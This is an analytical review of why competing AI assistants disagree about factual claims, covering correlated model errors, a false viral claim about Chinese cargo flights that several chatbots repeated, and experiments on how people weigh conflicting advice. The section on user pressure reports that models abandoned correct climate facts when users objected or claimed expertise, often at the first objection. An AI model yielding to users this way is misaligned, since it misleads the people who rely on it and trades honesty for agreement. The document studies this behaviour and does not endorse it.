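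In May the labels had no definitions, the models had to reply with only a label, and three of the five systems couldn't search the web. By August the researchers had changed all of this and brought in newer models, so it is impossible to attribute differences in the results to any one change. They also warn against comparing numbers across the two scales. A fifth label gives models another option between the extremes, which would by itself reduce complete splits.

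A fairer measure is the share of claims that one model rated on the true side and another on the false side. In May that share was at least 34%, if Misleading belongs on the false side. In August it was between 11% and 23%, depending on how many of the two-step gaps were between Mostly True and Mostly False. Real contradictions seem to have become less common.

Web search probably contributed to the disagreement. The May panel included the same Gemini model with and without search, and the two versions chose the same label on only 75% of claims. Some of that difference may be run-to-run variation.

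Search doesn't settle every disagreement it could. One claim produced one of the widest splits in both rounds, although the researchers describe the August set as entirely fresh. The claim is that an index of gender equality offers a downloadable dataset with a field labelled "required annual change", which anyone could check by opening the file. GPT-5.4, without search, answered True in May, and GPT-5.6-Sol, with search, answered False in August. Grok answered True.

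The test may also create disagreement by making models pick a label even when they have too little evidence, since two models in that position can easily pick different ones. For example, Grok answered True and Gemini False to the claim that no lossless copy of a little-known album exists. The right response was probably that a web search can't establish this. The labels also overlap, even with definitions. A claim with one small error could fit either Mostly True ("largely accurate with minor caveats") or Mixed ("both accurate and inaccurate elements").

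Jordanov and colleagues reply that some models often declined to judge claims in early trials while others never did, so letting models abstain would have mixed willingness to answer with judgement about the facts. This is a good reason for their design. They add that a refusal is no use to someone checking a claim, which is less convincing, because "I couldn't confirm this" is useful to anyone about to share a rumour, and an assistant can say it in an ordinary chat.

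### Questions with clearer answers, and questions with none

Assistants disagree less when the question is precise. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked six chatbots 2,100 factual questions drawn from same-day BBC reporting over two weeks in February. The best systems got more than 90% of the multiple-choice questions right, often within hours of the event. Two systems that are each right more than 90% of the time must both be right, and so agree, on more than 80% of questions. Accuracy fell by 11–13% when the chatbots had to answer in their own words, so they could disagree more often.

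Yang and Wang (2026), cited by Jordanov and colleagues, found that leading models of similar accuracy gave different answers to 16–38% of the questions in two reasoning benchmarks. The pairs of models in the Lenz test differed on 24–51% of claims. Users' claims therefore seem to divide models more than exam questions do, though the choice of five labels may account for some of the gap.

Assistants disagree more on disputed issues. Triedman and Shmatikov (2025), in *MILLSTONE*, took 107 American controversies from Britannica's ProCon website, including gun control and fighting in ice hockey. They put each one to five models 90 times, using six neutral wordings. On 26 issues, all the models chose the "pro" side at rates within ten percentage points of each other. On 12 issues, at least two models were more than 80 points apart. With 90 repetitions, run-to-run variation can't explain gaps that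 large.

These are older models, such as Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The researchers define their issues as matters of opinion. Some issues are partly factual, such as whether hosting the Olympics benefits a city's economy, but the figures don't measure how often models disagree about contested facts.

The second half of the experiment shows how easily the material a model is given can change its answer. Triedman and Shmatikov added published arguments to the question, much as a web search would. When one of Meta's Llama models was given only arguments against the Affordable Care Act, the US health insurance law, it opposed the law every time. When a single argument in favour was added, it opposed the law only 6.7% of the time. For eight of the nine models tested, a single argument moved the result by more than 50 percentage points on at least one issue. Claude Opus 4 refused to take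 a position on gun control 83% of the time when given no arguments, but such refusals disappeared once it was given any.

Two assistants that find different articles could therefore give opposite answers even if they ran on the same model. Assistants do rely on different sources, and search quality is only part of the reason. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI*, an account of the BBC test, notes that the BBC restricts AI companies from copying its site. Companies that respect the restriction will cite the BBC less.

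All the models in these three tests came from American companies, so the results can't show how much a Chinese or European model's answers would differ from theirs. The difference could be much larger on questions such as the status of Taiwan or Crimea, where governments hold incompatible official positions.

### Timing

Two people can get different answers because they asked on different days. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* tested leading chatbots on the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. The questions ranged from simple facts to civic topics such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Many answers were accurate, and no model repeated the core misinformation on the more sensitive civic questions. The weaknesses were mostly in the details. Chatbots presented old figures or policies as current, and in a handful of cases they clearly failed to give consistent answers.

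Several models also gave the rules for one part of the UK as if they applied to the whole country. Someone in Edinburgh might get the English rule from one assistant and the Scottish rule from another, and see a contradiction even though each rule is correct where it applies.

Contradictions about breaking news are harder to explain away because the questions have clear answers, such as whether a picture is real or fake. In its separate trial with viral claims, Full Fact recorded 39 major errors in five months, 33 of them before it had published its own verdict. Its list shows only one of the five systems going wrong in 16 of those 33 cases, and never all five. Another assistant might therefore have exposed most of the errors that Full Fact caught.

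These results may make the assistants look worse than they are in normal use. Google and OpenAI both objected to the use of a developer channel, and OpenAI added that some prompts contained links to social media posts instead of the images or videos themselves. A model that can't open an image can only infer what it shows from the surrounding text.

New information doesn't always make assistants' answers agree. Grok at first invented a quotation from Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York. After Full Fact published its article, Grok corrected that mistake but claimed that Mamdani was not the mayor.

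### Pressure from the user

Users can also argue an assistant out of a correct answer. In November 2026, UNESCO and University College London published a report on how well AI models handle climate information. Euronews' *Can you trust AI on climate?* (2026) puts the models' initial accuracy at about 90% for questions in English. The researchers then challenged 15 models on their correct answers. Das's *AI models abandon climate facts at the first sign of user push-back* (2026) reports that accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points under sustained pressure, and that about eight in ten of the concessions came at the first objection.

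When an assistant changes its answer under pressure from a user, the result could easily look like disagreement between assistants. For example, if someone argues with ChatGPT until it changes its answer, then asks Claude the same question once, the two final answers may conflict even though both assistants started with the same correct one.

Illingworth (2026), in *I Told ChatGPT I Was a Scientist*, explains that each of the 15 models abandoned a significant share of its correct answers. The title of IBTimes UK's *All 15 AI Models Eventually Agreed with False Climate Claims* (2026) could wrongly suggest that they abandoned all of them. Illingworth also points out that the UNESCO report gives no results for individual models in this experiment, so users can't look up how their own assistant behaved.

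Illingworth therefore tried a similar test on ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, in 27 conversations about three false claims. No assistant changed its answer at the first objection. Claude and Gemini kept calling the claims false. The free version of ChatGPT stopped calling them false in five of its nine conversations, four of them after Illingworth claimed to be a climate scientist. The test is tiny, but it suggests that current products may be firmer than the UNESCO average, and that some are firmer than others.

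CXM's *Questioning AI Rarely Improves Its Answers, Study Finds* reports that challenging four models with prompts such as "Are you sure?" and "You are wrong" did not reliably lead them to the right answer. Gemini 3 Pro, though, mostly kept its correct answers and corrected some of its mistakes. If models differ in how easily they change their answers when challenged, two assistants that had agreed can end up disagreeing after the same objection.

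The models may also give different answers to hard questions before anyone objects. Accuracy was only 33.8% on questions about how several climate policies interact, according to IBTimes UK. Das describes that score as barely above chance. The models also did better in English than in the other languages tested, so two people who ask the same question in different languages may get different answers.

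### How much of the disagreement is about facts

In the Lenz data for August, the models disagreed on 632 claims. Of these, 63% had a gap of only one step, and most of those are probably differences over labels. Another 17% had a gap of three or four steps, which always puts models on opposite sides. The remaining 19% had a gap of two steps and could be differences over labels or disputes about fact. Taken at face value, these figures give a rough estimate that between 17% and 37% of disagreements are disputes about fact.

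A wide gap can still come from wording. On a rough reading of the twenty widest splits, about eight depend on what a word or phrase covers. One depends on what "illegal" means in a claim about slavery. Another, the claim that chickens existed before chicken eggs, depends on whether a chicken egg is one laid by a chicken or one that hatches into a chicken. The rest have answers that someone could look up or work out, such as whether a Bulgarian politician made a particular statement.

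If the same proportions held for every gap of two steps or more, about 14% of all claims would involve a dispute about fact, which is a little over one in five disagreements. This estimate is rough because it rests on twenty extreme examples. It also leaves out factual disputes behind one-step gaps, where one model may choose Mostly True instead of True because it found an error the other missed. But each model judged each claim only once, so some of the apparent disputes would probably disappear if someone asked again.

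## Whether agreement between assistants is a sign of truth

Someone who gets the same answer from a second assistant will feel more confident in it. How much more confident they should be depends on how often each assistant is right and how often the two make the same mistakes. The Lenz comparison can't settle this because it had no answer key. But simple probability shows how much agreement should raise confidence under different assumptions, and studies with known answers show which assumptions are realistic.

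### Two models and a yes-or-no claim

Suppose two models each judge whether a claim is true, and each is right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are right on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of claims and both are wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. They therefore agree on 68% of claims, and when they agree they are right 64/68 = 94% of the time, compared with 80% for either model alone.

Real models tend to be wrong about the same claims. Statisticians measure this with a correlation, r, which is 0 if the two models' errors are unrelated and 1 if the models always err together. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, set out the standard formula. If the error rates are p₁ and p₂, both models are wrong on this share of claims:

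p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If two assistants each have an error rate of 20% and their errors have a correlation of 0.6, they will both be wrong on 13.6% of questions. Chance overlap accounts for 4 percentage points (0.2 × 0.2), and the correlation adds the other 9.6 (0.6 × 0.2 × 0.8).

| | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 64% | 73.6% |
| Both wrong | 4% | 13.6% |
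| They disagree | 32% | 12.8% |
| Shared answer is right, when they agree | 94% | 84% |
| Share of the first model's errors that the second contradicts | 80% | 32% |

Correlated models agree more often, on 87% of claims, but their agreement is much weaker evidence of truth. Their shared answer is right 84% of the time, only slightly more often than a single model's answer, which is right 80% of the time.

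When the two models disagree about a yes-or-no claim, exactly one of them is right. If they are equally accurate, each has a 50% chance of being right. Correlation between their errors makes disagreement rarer but doesn't change these odds. Someone who trusted the first answer at 80% should now trust it at 50%, a far bigger change than the rise to 84% that agreement would justify.

A user who knows that one model is more accurate should side with it when the two disagree, but with less confidence than usual. If one is right 90% of the time and the other 70%, and they err independently, the better model alone is right on 0.9 × 0.3 = 27% of claims and the weaker one alone on 0.1 × 0.7 = 7%. The better model is therefore right in 27 of every 34 disagreements, or 79%, compared with its usual 90%. Correlated errors raise the 79% figure, because the weaker model is then less often right when the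 better one is wrong. With a correlation of 0.3, it would be about 89%.

### How often models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of shared mistakes. It used models' answers to multiple-choice exam questions on two public leaderboards to measure how often two models chose the same wrong option when both were wrong. On the Helm leaderboard, which had 71 models and four options per question, the average pair did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen wrong options at random. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%.

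Models from the same company gave the same wrong answer more often, as did more accurate models, even from different companies. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions they both missed, although the researchers knew of no public link between the two. A user who consulted both would have gained little independent confirmation. The models studied are several generations old and include Meta's Llama 3.1 and 3.2.

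These percentages measure how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong, not how often both are wrong. For a yes-or-no claim the figure is always 100%, because there is only one wrong answer. A bare verdict of true or false is therefore a poor thing to compare. If the two correlated models in the table had to name a date or a person instead, and matched on only 42% of their joint errors, a shared answer would be right about 93% of the time instead of 84%. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) likewise explains that agreement between different models can work well on reasoning problems because correct answers coincide while independent wrong ones vary.

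Assistants can also agree on a wrong answer. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models which missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but a majority vote of 15 models was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) mostly examined how often a model agrees with itself. For the audit, 53 graduate students collected 265,000 answers from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family, asking each question 50 times. On a set of hard science questions, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of cases, and 48% of those consistent answers were wrong. Across all cases in that set, its most common answer was wrong 52% of the time, so consistency barely predicted accuracy. Some of the consistency came from the test's layout, since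 the model tended to avoid option D whatever it contained.

Ding also compared GPT-4.1 with Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 on 46 of the science questions. GPT-4.1 and Sonnet gave the same wrong answer on 10 of the 14 questions they both missed, or 71%, compared with the 38% Ding estimated for chance. The result for Haiku was similar. Opus shared 6 of 12 wrong answers with GPT-4.1, which could be chance. On six questions all four models were wrong, and on one of these they all answered D when the answer key had B. Ding warns that a few of the questions may be ambiguous or have the wrong answer listed, in which case the models' agreement would be better evidence of truth than it appears.

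*Agreement Is Not Validity* (Cohn, Fonteles and colleagues, October 2026) tested newer models on a task that calls for more interpretation. The researchers gave GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 5 excerpts from 100 online maths lessons and asked why the pupil had gone wrong. The options included a conceptual gap, a slip in the working and "not applicable", for excerpts with too little evidence to tell. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Pairs of models scored between 0.755 and 0.781 with each other, but each model scored only between 0.524 and 0.597 with the answers two human experts had agreed on. The models' majority answer scored 0.568 against the experts' answers, no better than the best single model.

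All three models erred in the same direction. They diagnosed a conceptual gap too readily and chose "not applicable" for only 9–10% of excerpts, compared with 21% for the experts. In one case, the recording cut out before the pupil finished answering. The experts made no diagnosis, but all three models diagnosed a conceptual gap. Assistants could similarly mislead people about a rumour that nobody can yet confirm, by agreeing on an answer when they should all say that the evidence is missing.

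The experts are an imperfect standard, because their agreement with each other before they discussed their differences was only 0.588, about the same as the models' agreement with the experts' final answers. Cohn and colleagues also chose excerpts that were hard to classify and gave every model the same instructions and examples, which may have pushed the models towards the same errors. The result shows that models from three companies can interpret evidence similarly to each other but differently from trained people. It doesn't measure how often models make the same errors about factual claims.

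### Counting independent voices

A correlation can be turned into an effective number of independent voices. Suppose N models have equally variable errors and every pair has correlation r. The variance of their average error is then (1 + (N − 1)r)/N times the variance for one model. For n independent models it would be 1/n times. Setting the two equal gives

n = N / (1 + (N − 1)r)

If the correlation between models is 0, ten models count as ten independent ones, and if it is 1, they count as one. For any correlation above 0, the effective number of independent models approaches 1 divided by the correlation as more are added, so adding another eventually adds almost nothing. With a correlation of 0.6, even a thousand models would be worth fewer than 1.7 independent ones.

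Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, applied the formula to copies of a small model, Llama 3.1 8B. Each copy started with $100 and bet on which of two answers to a question was correct. The questions came from TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions rather than future events, which makes the study fairly relevant to contested facts. Ten copies had an error correlation of 0.70, which made them equivalent to 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.70), or about 1.4 independent forecasters. The market chose correctly 67.6% of the time, no better than the 70.2% for a single copy. Using 40 copies raised the effective number only to about 1.5.

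Two other studies used the formula on models from competing companies. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had three of this year's leading models pick the better of two AI responses.

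| Study | Models | Average error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Begin and colleagues | Ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B | 0.70 | 1.4 |
| Begin and colleagues | Ten models, at the correlation found between four small model families | 0.40 | 2.2 |
| Kohli | Nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Hossain and colleagues | GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 |

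The last row is the most relevant to people who consult rival assistants today, and its correlation is close to the 0.6 in the worked example. However, the three models were much more accurate than 80%, averaging about 92%. Agreement between models this strong is reliable despite the correlation, mainly because each model is reliable alone. If two models had that accuracy and correlation, a shared answer would be right about 95% of the time, compared with over 99% if they were independent.

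Choosing models from different companies helps less than one might expect. In Kohli's panel, the three most similar pairs each combined models from different companies, with Claude and Gemini the closest. Gorbett and colleagues compared 15 models with downloadable weights by reading their internal activity. Pairs from the same family both accepted 9.8% of false claims, compared with 8.9% for pairs from different families. This small advantage disappeared when they used another method to read the models' activity.

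Adding weaker models makes a panel more independent, but it can also make the majority vote less accurate. When Hossain and colleagues added five small models to six leading ones, the effective number of independent models rose from 1.9 to 3.8. The majority vote of all eleven was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone.

Another possibility is to give copies of one model different roles, as Duke's AI council does. When Begin and colleagues assigned roles such as skeptic and domain expert, the correlation between the copies' errors fell from 0.60 to 0.44. Accuracy rose from 70.4% to 73.2%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Roles can therefore make a model's errors more varied, but they probably won't improve accuracy much.

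It isn't clear why models err together. Begin and colleagues blame preference optimisation, a stage of training that pushes a model towards answers people prefer. In one model family, this stage raised the correlation between copies of the same model from 0.56 to 0.80, but that doesn't show that rival models become more alike. Hossain and colleagues gave three small models a short round of a different kind of preference training and found that the correlation between them fell slightly.

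The formula also averages over pairs of models, so it can miss how often a whole panel fails together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 maths problems to 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 failed on the same 17 problems (5.2%), whereas a calculation from the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. No method of choosing among the models' answers could have given a user the right answer to those problems.

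### Shared flaws or hard questions

Models could fail together simply because some questions are hard, even if nothing about their training or sources makes them alike. For example, two models might always be right on the easy half of a set of claims, and each be right 60% of the time, independently of the other, on the hard half. Each would be right 80% of the time overall, but both would be wrong on 8% of claims, twice the 4% expected if their errors were independent across the whole set. Their errors would have a correlation of 0.25.

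Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, raise this objection against earlier research, including a study by Kim and colleagues that Garg co-wrote. They reanalysed the two leaderboards with a statistical model that accounted for each question's difficulty. Most of the excess agreement shrank sharply, and some pairs of models appeared to agree slightly less than independent models would. They argue that whether models agree "too much" depends on what the analyst decides they should have agreed on anyway.

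Jo and colleagues are just as cautious about concluding that models are not similar. Analysts usually estimate a question's difficulty from how many models get it wrong, so a mistake that all the models share makes the question look hard. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, the similarity between them seemed to vanish, and it reappeared as they added other companies' models. They conclude that the Helm data can't establish whether the models are similar, while the Hugging Face data do show some real similarity, with models grouping by developer.

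Two of the studies above measured difficulty separately. Kohli measured it by disagreement among the 100 human judges and found that it explained only 7% of the panel's shortfall from what independent models would have achieved, or 13.5% with a finer measure. Hossain and colleagues estimated difficulty from the errors of smaller models, and when they adjusted for it, the correlation between leading models barely changed, from 0.465 to 0.467. Neither measure is perfect, since a question can be easy for people and hard for every AI model.

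Difficulty alone can also explain only a limited correlation between two models' errors. If a model does no worse than guessing on any yes-or-no claim, it is wrong at most half the time when the other model is wrong. Two models that are each right 80% of the time would both be wrong on at most 10% of claims, so their errors would have a correlation of at most about 0.38. A higher correlation requires claims that lead both models towards the wrong answer. On a second set of comparisons, about safety, the three leading models in Hossain and colleagues' study had an average accuracy of 71% and an error correlation of 0.60. The same reasoning gives a limit of about 0.30, so either the models or the people who labelled the data shared a bias.

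For someone deciding whether to believe two assistants that agree, how often both are wrong matters more than why. In the example with easy and hard claims, a shared answer is right 89% of the time, not 94%, even though the models have no flaw in common. The reason for shared errors matters more to companies and regulators, because building more varied models would help with shared flaws but might do little for questions that are hard for any system.

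### Disagreement as a warning

The same studies suggest that an assistant is more likely to be wrong when a rival contradicts it. Kohli's nine models were unanimous on 319 of 1,000 items, and their answer was wrong on 9% of them. When at least one model dissented, the majority was wrong 37% of the time, about four times as often. The 9% error rate is still far higher than the 0.02% that nine independent models would produce, so unanimity is much weaker evidence than it looks.

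*Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) reports a similar result with a subtler measure, the probability that a second model assigns to the first model's answer. A low probability predicted mistakes better than the first model's own uncertainty did on tests of general knowledge, trivia and arithmetic.

Agreement is less informative than disagreement. In Gorbett and colleagues' study, a second model exposed only about 40% of the false claims that the more accurate model had accepted. On three of the test sets, which covered reading comprehension, inference and film reviews, between 8% and 37% of the claims that both models accepted in their ordinary answers were false. On simple facts, such as whether one number is larger than another, the figure was below 3%.

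The researchers also describe a check that needs no answer key, which is to ask each model about a claim and then, separately, about its opposite. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one. After correcting for the models' tendency to say yes, they caught between 30% and 78% of shared errors this way, depending on the test set. Users could try this with two assistants. The check can't catch a false belief that an assistant holds consistently, which is the more likely problem when a false story has spread widely.

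### When most of the assistants are wrong

*False Claim that China is Supporting Iran in the War* (Lin, 2025) describes how a claim spread during the war between Israel and Iran. On 14 June 2025, anonymous accounts on X posted a screenshot from the flight-tracking site Flightradar24 and said it showed a Chinese cargo plane secretly flying to Iran. A commentator with a large following called it military aid. On 17 June the Telegraph, a British newspaper, reported on the claim, and other outlets repeated it, citing the Telegraph.

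The planes belonged to Cargolux, a Luxembourg airline. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news outlets, looked up the flight numbers and found that none of the planes had landed in Iran or crossed its airspace. Flightradar24 explained that the plane icon over Iran marked an estimated route that the site drew after losing the plane's signal. Cargolux also denied the claim.

On 20 June NewsGuard asked eleven leading chatbots whether Flightradar24's data showed China sending military aid to Iran by cargo plane. Six repeated the claim as fact: DeepSeek, Meta AI, Gemini, Mistral, Pi and You.com. Perplexity's and Grok's automated accounts on X had also told users that versions of it were true, and Perplexity's cited "multiple credible reports".

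The many reports all rested on one piece of evidence, a misread screenshot. This is a new form of Goldman's example of the guru's followers, with newspapers repeating the posts and chatbots repeating the newspapers. In *AI False Claims Monitor*, NewsGuard's full report for the month, Talbot and Olson (2025) attribute the errors to search results flooded with the false story. They add that a chatbot can't contact the tracking company and the airline, which is what settled the question.

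A majority vote of the eleven chatbots would have endorsed the false claim. If a user had picked three at random, there was a 58% chance that at least two would repeat it. But in 30 of the 55 possible pairs, one chatbot repeated the claim and the other didn't, so a user who compared two would have seen a disagreement slightly more than half the time. In 15 pairs, or 27%, both repeated the claim and would have falsely confirmed it.

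The case is extreme because it was the false claim that chatbots repeated most widely in a bad month, when they failed to correct false claims 40% of the time. The rate fell to 25% in July, according to NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025). The assistants have also changed since then. In NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), reporters asked several of them why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled, and every one rejected the premise. A user who compared these correct answers would have seen the same unanimity that a shared mistake produces.

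## What people do with conflicting AI answers in experiments

Six studies from 2024 to 2026 tested what people do when AI advice conflicts with other advice or with itself. None showed people two competing assistants disagreeing about a disputed claim, so the evidence is indirect. But most measured whether a conflict makes people give up wrong answers more readily than right ones.

### Second opinions on film reviews

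In *Does More Advice Help?*, Lu, Wang and Yin (2024) asked American crowd workers to judge whether 20 film reviews were positive or negative. An AI model also judged each review and got 15 right. In the first experiment, with 428 people, a control group saw only the model's verdict. Three other groups also saw a second opinion from another worker, who had judged the review without seeing the model's verdict. The researchers chose these second advisers so that they agreed with the model about 77%, 50% or 30% of the time, depending on the group.

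People who saw second opinions followed the model less, both when it was wrong and when it was right. Where the second adviser usually agreed with the model, over-reliance (following the model when it was wrong) fell by 12.0 percentage points, and under-reliance (rejecting it when it was right) rose by 6.1. The model was right 75% of the time, so in every 100 reviews, the fall in over-reliance prevents about 3 mistakes (25 × 0.12) and the rise in under-reliance adds about 4.6 (75 × 0.061). The researchers found no significant change in accuracy. If people reacted in the same way to a worse model, second opinions would improve accuracy only if the model was right less than about 66% of the time.

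On individual reviews, people were less likely to follow the model when a second opinion disagreed with it, but no more likely to when one agreed. The model was wrong on 25% of reviews overall. Going by the agreement rates that Lu and colleagues report, it was wrong about 43% of the time when an adviser who usually agreed with it dissented. When one of the contrarian advisers dissented, it was wrong only about 26% of the time, because those advisers contradicted it nearly as often when it was right as when it was wrong. Yet people cut their reliance on the model by similar amounts in both cases.

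Many participants can't have read the reviews properly. Each review had 280 to 300 words, and the median participant finished the whole experiment in under three minutes, so reading every review would have meant reading about 2,000 words a minute. A bonus of up to a dollar for accuracy did not slow participants down much. The results may therefore reflect how people use verdicts as a shortcut more than how they weigh them.

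In a second experiment, some of the 516 participants were told that the second opinions came from another AI model, although they were the same human judgements as before. The label made no significant difference. Accuracy fell significantly in two of the four groups that saw second opinions. Unlike in the first experiment, people sometimes relied less on correct advice about a review even when the second opinion agreed with it.

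In the third experiment, with 336 people, the second opinion appeared only if the participant clicked a button. Just over a third of those who had the button used it. Lu and colleagues compared those who used it with people of similar age, education and background who had no button. Among the 31 users whose second advisers usually agreed with the model, over-reliance was 47%, compared with 61% for their matches, and under-reliance did not rise significantly. Among the 44 whose advisers usually disagreed with the model, over-reliance fell but under-reliance rose.

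This is the most encouraging result of the three experiments, but it depends on 31 people who chose to ask for a second opinion. Nobody knows which members of the control group would have asked, and people who ask may be more careful to begin with. They were also not very good at knowing when to ask, requesting a second opinion on 51% of the reviews that the model got wrong and 47% of those it got right.

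### Several answers from one model

In *One vs. Many*, Lee, Son and colleagues (2024) asked 252 people in the US and UK which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science. The answer is the UK, but ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, sometimes said Germany. Participants, who were not allowed to search for information, first gave their own answer. They then read one, two or three passages based on ChatGPT's replies, some naming the UK and others Germany, and answered comprehension questions.

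People nearly always abandoned their first answer when the passages agreed on a different one. Of the 42 people whose first answer conflicted with two or three unanimous passages, 40 switched, including 15 of the 16 who had been right. When three passages split two to one, only 38 of 54 people switched to the majority's answer. They did so 71% of the time when the majority was right and 69% when it was wrong, so a dissenting passage made people less likely to switch but no better at telling which answer was correct. One participant who counted the passages said, "I was confident because Germany came out twice out of the three passages."

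These numbers are small. The question was also part of a comprehension test, so some people may have repeated claims from the passages without believing them.

Conflicting passages also lowered people's opinion of the assistant. Lee and colleagues found that average comprehension scores were about the same with and without a conflict. After they adjusted for other differences, such as how many of the passages were correct, a conflict improved scores, and several participants said the contradiction had made them stop and think. The improvement was clear only for people who read two passages. Those who read three seem to have relied on counting instead, perhaps because comparing three texts took too much effort.

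Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025), in *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity*, showed 19 people at a university ten GPT-4 answers to one question. They found no statistically significant differences in trust or workload between seeing one answer and seeing ten, which is unsurprising with so few people. In interviews, one participant thought the model was "pretty reliable" because the ten answers overlapped so much. Another took the variety in the answers as a sign that it was "really knowledgeable". If other users react in these ways, an assistant could gain their trust whether its answers agree or differ.

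One of the researchers' questions was a logic puzzle about which of three unrelated women can have an elder brother. Keira is the oldest in her family and has a brother, Clarissa is the youngest in hers and has a brother, and Olive is the youngest in hers and has a sister. The answer is Clarissa. The researchers reproduce ten GPT-4 answers, eight of which start by naming Keira, and some of those eight later contradict themselves. Readers who counted the opening lines would have chosen Keira, but they might have noticed the problem if they had followed the reasoning.

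Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, examined contradictions within a single AI answer. They gave 308 people difficult factual questions with answers from a fictional chatbot, varying whether each answer was right, included an explanation and had clickable sources. Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. But 3 of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained contradictory statements, and people relied on those answers less than on wrong answers with a consistent explanation or none.

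This is one of the few results in which a conflict led people away from mistakes. It may be easier to notice that one text contradicts itself than to decide which of two coherent texts is false. But Kim and colleagues used only three contradictions, all naturally occurring, so those questions may have differed from the others in other ways. The contradictions they counted all accompanied wrong answers, so the result doesn't show whether people would have abandoned right answers just as readily if the explanation had been inconsistent.

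### Panels of one, three and five advisers

Tsuchiya and Baba have the fullest data on what happens as a panel grows. They recruited 348 people through a Japanese crowdsourcing site and gave each person 50 cases from one of three tasks: predicting incomes from US census profiles, whether a defendant in Florida would reoffend within two years, or whether someone at a speed-dating event would want to see their partner again. Without help, people were right about 64% of the time.

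The advisers were decision trees, simple programs that reach a prediction through a series of questions about the profile. Each was right on 35 of the 50 cases (70%), but they were wrong on different ones. GPT-4o turned each tree's main reasons into a short explanation, so participants read something like a chatbot's answer.

Three advisers were better than one on two of the tasks. On incomes, average accuracy was 73.7% with three advisers and 70.6% with one. On dating, median accuracy was 68% with three and 64% with one. On reoffending, the number of advisers made no significant difference. Five advisers were not significantly better than one on any task. With only about 30 people in each group, this doesn't prove that five are worse than three, but it gives no reason to use more than three.

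Whether people changed their answer depended far more on how the panel split than on its size. The table shows how often they changed it when it conflicted with their only adviser or with the majority of a panel.

| Panel | Income | Reoffending | Dating |
|---|---|---|---|
| One adviser | 54% | 33% | 43% |
| Three, unanimous | 84% | 56% | 63% |
| Three, split 2–1 | 44% | 28% | 35% |
| Five, unanimous | 88% | 67% | 65% |
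| Five, split 4–1 | 74% | 38% | 42% |
| Five, split 3–2 | 30% | 21% | 28% |

When all three advisers gave the same wrong answer, people who had been right switched to it 79% of the time on incomes, 58% on reoffending and 68% on dating. When one adviser dissented, these figures fell to 40%, 25% and 35%.

But a dissenter also made people less likely to correct their own mistakes. When someone was wrong about an income and all three advisers were right, the person switched 90% of the time, compared with 46% when only two were right. The other tasks showed the same pattern. When people's first answer conflicted with the majority, their final answers were right 53% to 57% of the time after unanimous advice and 47% to 51% after a split. Dissent led people to keep more of their first answers, whether right or wrong, and so did not make them more accurate in these cases.

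Following a unanimous panel was usually a good idea in this experiment, because unanimous panels were right more often than divided ones. Suppose advisers err independently, each is right 70% of the time, and nothing else favours either answer. Each vote then multiplies the odds on its answer by 0.7/0.3, or 2.33, and opposing votes cancel out. After a 2–1 or 3–2 split, the majority is 70% likely to be right, the same as a single adviser. A 3–0 or 4–1 majority is 93% likely to be right, and a 5–0 majority is 99% likely.

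By that standard, people should have followed a 3–2 majority as often as they followed one adviser. On incomes, they followed the majority only 30% of the time, compared with 54% for a single adviser. Tsuchiya and Baba attribute this to confusion and the effort of weighing five conflicting opinions. They found that a 3–2 split did not significantly improve accuracy over people's first answers, but a 4–1 split improved accuracy on all three tasks. People may have been partly right to hesitate over a 3–2 split, because the trees all learned from the same 500 profiles and so probably split on the hardest cases, where a narrow majority would be right less than 70% of the time.

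People's confidence, measured on a seven-point scale, rose by about 0.4 to 0.5 points when all three advisers agreed and fell by about 0.2 points when they disagreed. Gaining confidence from agreement is reasonable if advisers who agree are more likely to be right, but people also became more confident when all three were wrong.

Participants gave different reasons for following the majority. One said that "the majority seemed more correct", while another felt obliged to go along with it. The researchers take these comments as signs of two kinds of conformity, one based on evidence and one on social pressure. The evidence for social pressure is weak, since people who said they felt more pressure switched significantly more often in only one of the nine combinations of task and panel size. In a further test, giving three advisers faces, names and a conversational tone had no significant effect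 on accuracy or reliance.

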